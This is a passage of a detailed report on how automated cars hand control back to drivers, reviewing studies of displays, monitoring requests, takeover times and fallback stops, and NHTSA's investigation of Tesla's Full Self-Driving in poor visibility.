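The bars did not make people watch the road more. Subtracting the columns shows that when uncertainty was high and the bars were red, people who had them spent 46 seconds looking at the film, compared with 44 seconds for people who had no bars. Interrupting the film did reduce the time people spent looking at it, and about four-fifths of that reduction came while the film was playing normally. After an interruption, people kept glancing up at the traffic unprompted, which Gerber and colleagues call monitoring "echoes".

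The heartbeat drew attention when the bars did not, possibly because it came with a red flash and stayed high for 40 seconds in fog, whereas the bars rose and fell throughout an ordinary drive in which the car never failed. A documentary may also be harder to leave than a search task. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars left people to decide whether to stop watching, and that an interruption removed the need to decide.

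They did not report how well anyone took over, so it is unclear whether the extra glances improve takeovers. The researchers had added special signs to the roadside and asked everyone to press a button on seeing one. The groups that looked at the road more were no better at spotting the signs, which is a reason to doubt that they would take over better. The display was also partly transparent, so some people who seemed to be watching the film may have been looking through it.

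### When the system is wrongly sure

In these experiments, the researchers decided what the display would show. Kunze and colleagues based the displayed heartbeat on the fog. For the film study, 18 experts watched the drive in advance and scored its difficulty from moment to moment. A display in a real car would have to use the system's internal confidence, which was a poor indicator of trouble in Kuhn's tests.

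A confidence display cannot reveal an error that the system makes with high confidence. At the roadworks, the software assigns high confidence to the old white lines, so the driver sees the same heartbeat of 50 and green bars as on an empty motorway while the car heads for the cones.

It could even be worse than having no display, because a calm display is a reason to look away. Suppose that drivers without a display catch half of all system limits. With one, they catch 90% of the limits where it shows doubt, but only 20% of those where it shows confidence. If the system is wrongly sure at a share *m* of its limits, drivers with the display catch

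0.9(1 − *m*) + 0.2*m* = 0.9 − 0.7*m*.

With *m* at 30%, drivers catch 69% of all limits, up from 50% without the display. But they catch only 20% of the limits where the system is wrongly sure, down from 50%. If *m* is above about 57%, drivers would be better off without the display. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *m* for a car on sale. The drop in watching is realistic, though, because the drivers with Helldin's bars did look away for longer.

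### Showing what the car has missed

One way around this is to show the driver what the system has detected and what it is about to do, without a confidence estimate. A driver who sees a pedestrian with no marker around them knows that something is wrong, even if the system has detected no problem.

Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Awareness to Intent*, their 2026 study of silent failures. They used a simulated Level 2 car whose head-up display drew graphics directly over the road, so drivers did not have to look away to compare the two. The 48 participants, all familiar with driver assistance, formed four groups of 12:

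- The first had no graphics.
- The second saw a coloured box around everything the car had detected: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and lights.
- The third saw the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds as a green line, with a shaded area for stopping.
- The fourth saw both the boxes and the path.

Half of the drivers drove a city route by day and half by night. Each met six silent failures, in which the car gave no alarm. In each failure, the hazard had no box, the green line ran straight through it, or both. Three hazards, such as a construction zone, were in view from the start, and three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, were hidden at first.

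Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than drivers who saw no graphics. The planned path increased trust more than the boxes did. It raised trust by about 16 points on its own and 21 points together with the boxes. The average trust score across all drivers was 46.

Higher trust is an odd benefit in this experiment, because drivers gave every rating after the car had failed to deal with a hazard. In some of these events, a green line on the windscreen marked the car's path and showed that it was about to hit someone. If seeing the path made drivers trust the car more, it may have reassured them when it should have alarmed them.

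Drivers took over in about 85% of the recorded failures, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. The displays were linked to takeovers only indirectly, because each of the three was associated with higher awareness, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over. Only the boxes on their own had a significant indirect effect on when drivers took over.

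The indirect result is weak evidence, because drivers rated their own awareness after each event. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian has good reason to feel aware, so the takeover may have raised the rating, rather than awareness leading to the takeover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. But with 12 drivers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate direct benefit.

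The drivers had also practised on a silent failure and then met six more on one drive, so they had good reason to look for missing boxes. An owner who sees correct boxes for months would probably stop checking them. Boxes also cannot help with a person whom neither the car nor the driver can see yet, because a driver can notice that a box is missing only once the person is in view. Drivers took over about a second later when the hazard was hidden at first.

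Even so, this is the only display discussed here that could show a driver that the car has misread the scene. At the roadworks, any driver looking at the road would notice a green line running into the cones.

### Asking the driver to watch

A monitoring request needs no interpretation because it only asks the driver to look. In 2013, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested such requests in a BMW simulator for *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled at up to 120 km/h in an automated car while doing a task on a screen. Six times, the car asked them to monitor because it was approaching something uncertain, such as a person standing by a broken-down car. Usually nothing happened, but twice, 2 seconds after the request, the person walked into the lane or a trailer rolled into it from roadworks. The driver then had 4 seconds to respond,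 and the paper describes no takeover request in these events. Another 16 people drove the same route manually.

| | Time to intervene after the danger began | Did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored with eyes only | 2.24 s | 10 of 33 |
| Monitored with hands on the wheel | 1.94 s | 2 of 20 |
| Drove by hand | 1.70 s | 0 of 25 |

After two seconds of watching, people were still not at the level of someone who had been driving all along. Nearly a third of those who only watched did nothing, and some participants said they had expected the automation to handle the situation. The two monitoring groups differ less clearly than the table suggests, because neither difference between them was statistically significant and the researchers sorted people by what they did, not by what they had been told to do. Those who put their hands on the wheel may therefore have been the more careful ones.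 Participants found the monitoring request comfortable and useful, though not especially safe, and preferred it to taking over completely every time.

In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave drivers more time and followed the monitoring request with a takeover request when necessary. The 38 people they analysed played tablet games while a simulated car drove through a town at 50 km/h. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, the car asked them to monitor. At two crossings in five, pedestrians stepped out and a takeover request came 7 seconds after the monitoring request, leaving 5 seconds to avoid a collision. On another drive, the same people got only the takeover request.

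| | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 | 15 of 67 |
| Hand on the wheel, on average | 0.4 s before the takeover request | 2.6 s after it |
| Started braking | 1.86 s after it | 2.30 s after it |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Workload, out of 100 | 21 | 27 |
| Confidence in the system, out of 100 | 84 | 75 |

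In hard braking, starting 0.44 seconds earlier reduces speed by another 13 km/h, which can decide whether a pedestrian survives. At the empty crossings, drivers braked unnecessarily in only one of 114 cases. Thirty-one of the 38 drivers preferred having the monitoring request.

Drivers in the first column had 12 seconds' notice in total, compared with 5 in the second, so the comparison does not show that two steps are better than one early takeover request. However, an early request would also have made drivers take over at the three crossings where nobody was waiting.

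On a final drive, the car asked for monitoring and pedestrians stepped out, but no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit them, with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had relied on the takeover request, although the researchers had told everyone that it would come only if the system detected the danger. The rest, like the drivers on the Swedish test track, saw the danger and waited, in this case for a beep. They braked later and harder than before, and their shortest time to collision fell to about 2 seconds.

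Lu and colleagues suggest that drivers may have learned to respond to the request rather than to the pedestrians, and that they may have trusted the requests too much because every earlier pedestrian had come with one. They propose testing whether varying the share of monitoring requests that lead to a takeover request would help. They also caution that the experiment was short and used one kind of hazard, and that people might start to ignore monitoring requests over months of use.

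A newer online experiment with 60 people covered a wider range of traffic and activities. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025; Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat study) tested an alert that prepared people for a takeover request. With the alert, participants felt better prepared, understood better why they had to take over, and were more satisfied with the timing. They found it only slightly easier to leave a distracting activity. These are opinions about simulated scenes, so they don't show whether the alert would make anyone brake sooner.

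Lu and colleagues point out that monitoring requests have a major advantage over confidence displays, because the car can base them on a map and its own position. It can ask for attention at every place of a type known to be difficult, without detecting a pedestrian there or calculating that its confidence is low. If traffic data includes the roadworks, the car can ask the driver to look up a kilometre before the cones, even if its cameras later misread the lines. The driver must still notice the problem and act without waiting for a second signal.

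### Asking the driver a question

A car could also ask the driver for one missing piece of information and keep driving. Marcel Walch and colleagues have worked on such designs. Suppose an automated car is stuck behind a slow lorry that blocks its sensors' view of the oncoming lane. The car asks whether the road is clear to overtake. The driver looks and answers, and the car either overtakes or stays behind the lorry.

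This has the driver interpret the scene, which people do well, and leaves the steering to the system. The driver also knows from the question exactly where to look, unlike with a general request to monitor. The greatest advantage is that the car stays safely behind the lorry if the driver doesn't answer, whereas an unanswered takeover request leaves it in danger.

However, the driver's answer quickly goes out of date. If the automated car and an oncoming car are both travelling at 80 km/h, they approach each other at about 44 metres per second. If 3 seconds pass between the driver's glance and the start of the manoeuvre, the oncoming car will be 133 metres closer than when the driver judged the road clear. The driver also has to judge what the car can do, since a gap long enough for someone who accelerates hard may be too short for a cautious system. A careful designer would let the driver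 cancel at any moment and have the car check the lane itself as soon as its sensors can see past the lorry.

Asking the driver a question works for only some system limits. The car has to detect that it lacks information, identify what to ask, and have time to wait for the answer. It can do this behind a lorry, but there is no time when a pedestrian steps out. A car that has misread the lines at the roadworks won't ask, because it hasn't detected a problem. A driver who wants to get past the lorry may also say yes without looking properly, like Feng's user who says "I'm ready".

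### Explaining the takeover

Giving the reason seems helpful when a car has to interrupt someone. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, tested this with 23 people aged 21 to 29, who played a number game on a tablet in a simulated automated car. Each drive led towards a construction zone with a hazard on the way, such as a driver swerving between lanes. In every drive, a beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled that the participant had to take over. Depending on the drive, the car also gave advance notice 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation straight after the beep, or notice and explanation together before it.

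| What the driver heard | Average rank (1 = best, 4 = worst) |
|---|---|
| Notice and explanation, then beep | 1.7 |
| Notice, then beep | 1.9 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.8 |
| Beep only | 3.6 |

Participants clearly wanted notice before a takeover. Adding an explanation to the notice improved its average rank by so little that the difference could be due to chance, and eight participants complained that the combination took too long or gave too much information. An explanation after the beep could also distract people from taking over. One participant knew to take over on hearing the beep, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me."

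The length of the message partly explains this. In one example, the car reported that a red car ahead had changed lanes three times in ten seconds, that its driver might be ill or drunk, and that the participant had to take over before the construction zone. The English version is 35 words long and takes about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace, so a driver who listened to the end would have had about one second left.

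Neither trust nor overall workload differed significantly between the versions, although people felt most hurried with the beep alone. Wiehr and colleagues had planned for 48 participants but had to stop at 23 because of the pandemic, so they could have missed a real difference. They concede that 30 seconds' notice is realistic for a construction zone on a map but not for another driver who suddenly starts to swerve.

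Explanations can also make people feel better informed than they are. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, compared eight ways of presenting information alongside a takeover request in an online study of 225 people. The information raised participants' ratings but not their objective awareness of the situation. This is another reason to be cautious about the silent-failure study, which relied on ratings alone.

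The most useful explanation before a takeover may be a few words that tell the driver where to look, such as "lanes shift left". The car doesn't need to explain why the software is having difficulty until after the takeover, when an in-car tutor could use that explanation to teach the driver about the limit.

### Workload, clutter and watching the display

The heartbeat made takeovers safer, but drivers who had it reported more effort than the other group and solved fewer of the search tasks, even in clear weather, when the heartbeat was slowest. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Before the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the display, or about 7 seconds in every minute. At 113 km/h, the car covers about 225 metres in that time.

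Most of those glances probably replaced glances at the tablet, so in a Level 3 car the display may reduce safety only slightly. In a Level 2 car, they would replace glances at the road. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up the effort over a long period if the system drove safely, and recommend displays that drivers can read with their peripheral vision. The coloured bars in the film study were also in people's peripheral vision, and people ignored them, so displays that demand less effort may also be easy to overlook.

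Adding information can reduce what drivers take in. In the silent-failure study, drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path rated their awareness almost half a point lower than drivers who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues put this down to clutter. In theory, though, the two fit together well, because a missing box shows that the car has not detected the pedestrian and the path shows that the car is going to hit them. A designer might show the path only when it would cross something that a second sensor has detected, although the display would then depend on that sensor.

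Drivers have nothing to check between monitoring requests, which may be why the requests lowered workload in the zebra-crossing experiment. How much attention they take depends on how often they come. On a street with a zebra crossing every 500 metres, a car doing 50 km/h reaches one every 36 seconds. If it asks for 12 seconds of attention each time, the driver spends a third of the journey watching the road. Most of those crossings will be empty, unlike those in the experiment, and Lu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tijerina and colleagues in which drivers came to disregard frequent notices that required no action.

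An interruption to the film is harder to ignore, and people seemed to tolerate it. The four groups in the film study gave the car nearly identical usability scores and remembered the films about equally well. But they were volunteers on a 14-minute drive, and someone who bought a Level 3 car to watch films on the way to work may be less patient.

The law may also restrict how makers use monitoring requests. Lu and colleagues describe such a request as turning a Level 3 car into a Level 2 car for a few seconds. British law requires a self-driving car to be safe without monitoring, so in Britain a maker could use these requests to make takeovers smoother, but not to get the car through a situation it cannot handle alone.

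## Timing the takeover request and planning for no response

Whether a takeover request works depends on how long the driver needs and how far ahead the car can detect trouble. The time budget runs from the request to when the driver must be in control to avoid harm. If the driver needs longer than that, the car has to handle the situation without the driver.

### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them simulator experiments, and collected 520 average takeover times, each for a group of drivers in one set of conditions. Takeover times were measured from the request, or from the hazard itself if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. Group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest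 came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Comparisons within the same study show what makes takeovers slower or faster:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
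| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The first row suggests that people take longer partly because they use the available time to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily bad.

The newer *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025) analysed 51 studies and also found that drivers took over more slowly when they had more time, by 1.8% for each extra second. But it found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic, perhaps because traffic keeps drivers alert. Zhang and colleagues had the advantage of comparing drivers within the same experiments, but few of those experiments varied traffic, so the effect of traffic remains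 uncertain.

Owners will probably respond more slowly than these averages suggest. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice alone shortens response times by about a second. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. However, people may hurry less in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but those were test drivers whose job was to be ready.

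### Why the slowest drivers matter most

If a driver has seven seconds to take over, doing so in two seconds instead of three rarely prevents a crash. The drivers who crash are those who need eight seconds, and the average takeover time contains little information about them.

*The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 people read magazine articles in a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h. The car asked them to take over when the lane lines ended, when temporary lines began at roadworks, or on a bend. Half of the drivers saw only a flashing symbol on the centre screen, and the others also heard a tone.

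| Time until hands were on the wheel | Symbol only | Symbol and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.04 s | 1.99 s |
| Average | 6.19 s | 2.29 s |
| 95th percentile | 20.95 s | 5.57 s |

The tone barely helped the typical driver. Nearly all the benefit went to the few who had missed the symbol, one of whom would have travelled about 290 metres before touching the wheel. Each column has only 21 or 22 takeovers, so the 95th percentile depends on one or two people. Still, a designer who looked only at the medians would have concluded that the tone was unnecessary.

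Groups of drivers with the same average takeover time can also differ in how often they respond too late. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that two groups both average 2.72 seconds. If the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds in the first group and 2.5 in the second, 1.8% of the first group and 5.5% of the second will need more than 7 seconds, while 0.3% and 2.0% will need more than 10. A longer time budget helps both groups, but some drivers will still be late, and no reasonable budget is long enough for someone who is asleep.

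### From the first reaction to stable control

Turning the wheel is only one step in taking over. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) timed the steps separately on the Swedish test track. Thirty-three participants sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver steered from the back seat. Participants could read or use a tablet. The request to take over came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach a stationary dummy car, and they had to hold down two buttons to take control.

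| Average time after the request | 9 s warning | 18 s warning |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the car's display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road from then on | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

These drivers typically had a hand on the wheel before they first looked at the road, or at about the same time, so a steering-wheel sensor could have registered a response from someone who had not yet seen where the car was going. The slowest drivers had ordinary problems. Two missed the buttons or let go too soon, and a third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook.

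Nobody hit the dummy car, whereas 28% of the drivers in the similar Level 2 tests had hit the object. The request had made it clear to these drivers that they now had to drive. With only 33 people, though, the true crash rate could be as high as about 9%. The earlier request also led to gentler driving, with peak sideways acceleration averaging 1.5 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² after the later one.

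Danger can keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied Level 2 takeovers on real roads, including 2,031 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Among drivers who braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 40 metres. This delay is partly because brakes need time to slow a car. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already, so someone who has just looked up from an email would probably need longer.

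Drivers can take much longer still to steady their steering. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that this took about 35 to 40 seconds. If a car is programmed to end the handover when the driver first touches the brake, it may withdraw its help too early.

Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, and with somewhat more crashes. Emergencies make drivers both react faster and brake and swerve harder, so the two occur together even if neither causes the other. The finding therefore doesn't mean that drivers should respond slowly.

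### What the time budget means in metres

At 120 km/h, a car travels 33.3 metres every second. A 7-second budget requires the car to recognise the problem 233 metres ahead, and a 10-second budget requires 333 metres. The last column below gives the minimum forward detection range that Regulation 157 requires for a Level 3 car approved for that speed.

| Speed | 3 s | 7 s | 10 s | Required sensor range |
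|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 117 m | 167 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 194 m | 278 m | 90 m |
| 120 km/h | 100 m | 233 m | 333 m | 130 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 253 m | 361 m | 150 m |

Makers of long-range radars and laser sensors commonly advertise ranges of 200 to 300 metres, in good conditions and for objects that reflect well. At 120 km/h, the best sensors can therefore detect an object just early enough for a 7-second takeover request, but usually not for a 10-second one. The system must also recognise whether the object is a problem. A radar may detect a stationary lorry at 250 metres before the software can determine whether it is in the lane or on the hard shoulder.

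At 120 km/h, a car covers the detection range that the regulation requires in less than 4 seconds. That range makes sense as a braking distance, because a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 128 metres. The rule ensures that the car can stop for an obstacle it detects, but it doesn't ensure that the driver has time to take over.

The car can announce some limits, such as a motorway exit or reported roadworks, a minute or more ahead because it knows about them from a map or traffic data and doesn't have to wait for its sensors to detect them.

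In the opposite case, the vehicle in front changes lane at the last moment and reveals a stopped car, say 3 seconds, or 100 metres, ahead. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to respond will have 9 metres left. The automated car, reacting in half a second and braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, would stop after about 86 metres, so it is the better fallback here however the warning is designed.

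Pipkorn and colleagues used such a scene, and their drivers coped because the request came at least 6 seconds before the vehicle ahead moved aside. A real car might have been able to give the 9-second warning, since the dummy was briefly visible over a crest about 11 seconds, or 214 metres, ahead. Its own sensors could not have detected the obstacle early enough for the 18-second warning, but another car or a roadside camera could have reported it.

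Slowing down also leaves more time to respond. A problem 200 metres ahead is 6 seconds away at 120 km/h and 9 seconds away at 80 km/h. If the system cannot reliably identify what lies ahead, it can therefore slow the car before determining whether to request a takeover, provided that this doesn't surprise the drivers behind.

### Sound, light, vibration and smell

The newest idea is to add a scent to the takeover request. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, combined peppermint with a beep. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about 3 seconds after the experimenter sprayed it. In the main experiment, they reported noticing it in 8 of 13 takeovers when the cue to spray came with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it came 3 seconds earlier. Technical faults left only 33 of the 54 planned takeovers, too few to show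 which timing works best. But the scent was too slow and too often unnoticed to use for an urgent request, and Wang and colleagues kept the beep for that. Scent might be suitable for gradually rousing a sleepy user long before a planned takeover.

The evidence for sound and vibration is much better. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, either one cut the average takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a visual signal alone. Combining signals helps a little more. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, summarised in the review by Liang and colleagues, people watching a video took control 2.42 seconds after a visual signal, 2.23 after a sound, 2.18 after a vibration and 1.95 after all three. A combination also gives the driver another signal if loud music drowns out the sound or a thick coat blocks the seat vibration.

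A visual signal can still tell the driver what to do, but its position matters. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people four requests each on public roads. In 72% of cases, the driver looked at the instrument panel before reaching for the wheel and pedals. A message there draws drivers' eyes away from the road as they prepare to take over. In Sekadakis and Yannis's analysis, head-up displays, which put the message in the driver's view of the road, were associated with takeover times about 15% shorter.

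It is less clear how urgent the signal should sound. Sekadakis and Yannis found takeover times 37% longer with urgent requests, while Zhang and colleagues found the shortest times in urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds compared with 3.95 when there was little urgency. An urgent request is different from an urgent situation, since an alarm can sound urgent on an empty road. A sensible compromise is to start with a clear but calm signal and make it stronger if the driver doesn't respond. Only the drivers who need the alarming version then get it, and false alarms annoy people less.

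### Countdowns, two stages and overlays

For a planned takeover, such as a motorway exit, a countdown lets the user finish an email and sit up properly. In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 9.3 seconds), so most didn't wait until the end. In another study in the review by Liang and colleagues, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. But a countdown has to end before the real deadline, because some people will wait until the last second to start taking over.

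A two-stage request first tells the driver to prepare and then to take over, much like the monitoring requests described earlier. In a 2025 experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues, drivers preferred a gap of 7 seconds between the stages. With a 9-second gap, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. If the driver needs another 7 seconds after the second signal, the car has to identify the problem 14 seconds ahead, which is 467 metres at 120 km/h. Two-stage requests therefore suit limits that are on a map but rarely those the sensors discover.

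Overlays on the windscreen can show the driver what to do. Alexander Eriksson and colleagues reported in 2019 that a coloured carpet on the road or an arrow helped people in a simulator choose between braking and changing lane, but didn't get them to look at the road or put their hands on the wheel any sooner. Zhang and colleagues also found that signals showing the direction of the hazard didn't shorten takeovers, though they noted that such signals might still improve what the driver does next.

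An overlay can mislead the driver because it depends on the same system that has just requested a takeover. If that system has failed to detect a motorcyclist in the next lane, a green arrow will direct the driver towards the rider, and a driver who has been watching the road for only two seconds may well follow it. Marking the hazard is safer than recommending a manoeuvre, unless a separate sensor has checked that the lane is clear.

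### Adapting the lead time to the driver

Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, according to the review by Liang and colleagues, largely because researchers tested different people in different situations. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm, so a longer budget isn't always better. An alternative is to predict how long the individual driver will need and add a margin.

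In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), the same researchers tried to find the right time margin. Fifty-seven people each took over nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h, with 7 seconds' warning of a crash ahead each time. Nobody had a collision. Those who had 5 or 6 seconds left after their first deliberate input did best overall. They steered more gently and felt less at risk.

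However, since everyone had the same 7 seconds, the people with 5 or 6 seconds left were those who had responded within a second or two. They may have been more alert or more skilled, so the result doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well with the same margin. Testing that would require an experiment that gave drivers different amounts of time.

The study also asked drivers how much time they would have liked, which was generally more than 7 seconds. From the answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule for a predicted takeover time *t*:

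- If *t* is 3 seconds or less, the budget is *t* + 6.35 seconds.
- If *t* is more than 3 seconds, the budget is *t* + 5.30 seconds.

This matched people's preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds, with an average error 13% smaller, but no participant has driven with it. It also has an odd drop in the middle, where a driver who needs 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 but one who needs 3.1 gets only 8.40. A designer could avoid the drop by using the straight line the researchers also fitted to the answers, 0.86*t* + 6.14.

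Adapting the timing of a takeover request to the user doesn't increase what the sensors can detect. If the camera shows that the user is holding a phone, the car may calculate that it should warn 44 metres earlier at 120 km/h, but it can do so only for a limit it has already identified. For everything else it has to adapt in advance, by driving more slowly or by prompting the user to put the phone down. It also has to predict the takeover time correctly.

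### When nobody responds

All 30 people who drove on public roads in the 2023 study switched off the automation within 10 seconds of each of their four takeover requests. But that is only 120 takeovers, and even if they were independent, a true late-response rate of about 2.5% could have produced the same result. A Level 3 car sold to the public has to be designed to handle late responses.

Regulation 157 sets out the sequence:

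1. The car sends the request and goes on driving. As the copy of the regulation on MarkLines explains, it must immediately suspend whatever the user was watching or doing on its built-in displays.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, it makes the request stronger and adds a vibration.
3. If the user has still not taken over, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It may start at once after a severe failure.
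4. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

Mercedes likewise gave users of Drive Pilot 10 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in that time and another 139 while braking, so it needs about 470 metres in all. It must send the request at least that far before a known exit. If an obstacle appears within sensor range, the car has to brake while the request is still sounding.

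A Level 2 car approved under Regulation 171 must also bring itself to a stop once it has classed the driver as unresponsive. The driver's failure to respond triggers this stop, rather than the system reaching a limit. In hands-free driving at 130 km/h, the car travels almost 600 metres in the 16.5 seconds allowed before it classes the driver as unresponsive. The stop may save a driver who has fainted on an empty road, but it comes far too late for one who is asleep as the car approaches the cones. American rules don't require such a stop, although General Motors designed its Super Cruise system to stop the car, switch on the hazard lights and call for help.

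Stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous. Suppose another driver, doing 120 km/h, realises from 150 metres away that the car ahead is stationary. With 2 seconds to react and hard braking at 7 m/s², that driver stops after 146 metres. At night, round a bend or behind a lorry, the driver may have less than 150 metres. The next section covers the fatal motorway stops of 2026.

The hard shoulder is much safer, but to reach it from the middle lane, a car needs sensors that can detect fast traffic behind it and software that can find a gap. The version of Regulation 157 in force since January 2023 added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A car that knows about a limit well in advance can also choose where to stop. If the user hasn't responded 2 km before the end of the motorway, the car can pull into a lay-by instead of stopping just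 before the exit.

How much depends on the driver is largely a matter of how good this last step is. Suppose that 2% of takeover requests get no response in time. The crash risks below are invented, but the pattern would be similar with others:

| What the car does | Chance of a crash if nobody responds | Crashes per 100,000 requests | Crashes avoided if half as many drivers fail to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
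| Switches off | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Stops in its lane | 2% | 40 | 20 |
| Stops on the hard shoulder | 0.1% | 2 | 1 |

Better alarms and more attentive drivers prevent hundreds of crashes with a car that just switches off, but only one with a car that reaches the hard shoulder. The second car's user doesn't have to judge within seconds whether the car can cope, because doing nothing is reasonably safe. A user who wakes up during the manoeuvre can make things worse by grabbing the wheel, since the regulation always lets the driver override the system.

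A safe stop still depends on the system detecting its limit, which it fails to do in the roadworks example.

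## What crash and defect investigations show

Crash investigations are a useful check on the experiments because the drivers were not in a study and had no reason to expect a failure. Two American agencies do most of this work. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why a crash happened but can only make recommendations.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

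In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in which conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. FSD is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. The investigation concerns this software, which NHTSA calls degradation detection.

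NHTSA ended the first phase on 18 March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that injured someone. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes. In each, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

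These two failures probably have a common cause. Glare that hides a car from the camera can also keep the software from recognising that it has missed something, so the driver gets neither help nor a warning from the system.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detection the next day. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them.

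NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis the day it closed the first phase. This more detailed stage could give it grounds to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). The number of cars covered rose from 2.4 million to about 3.2 million. In its opening notice, NHTSA raised concerns about the updated software as well as the original, and listed six more recent incidents to analyse. It still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

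### The time intervals in NHTSA's letter

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter says that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. A better alert that the cameras are impaired could correct the first misunderstanding, but it might not correct the second, which is about the driver's role.

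The letter asks for several time intervals, which together divide a warning into its parts:

| From | To | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, fog or dust first comes into view | The system recognises it | How quickly the system detects its own limit |
| The system recognises it | The system decides to stay on or switch off | How long the decision takes |
| The system first detects it | The driver gets an alert | How long the car leaves the driver uninformed |
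| The driver gets an alert | The system switches off | How long the driver has before the assistance ends |
| The last alert about visibility | The crash | How much notice the driver had, in crashes only |

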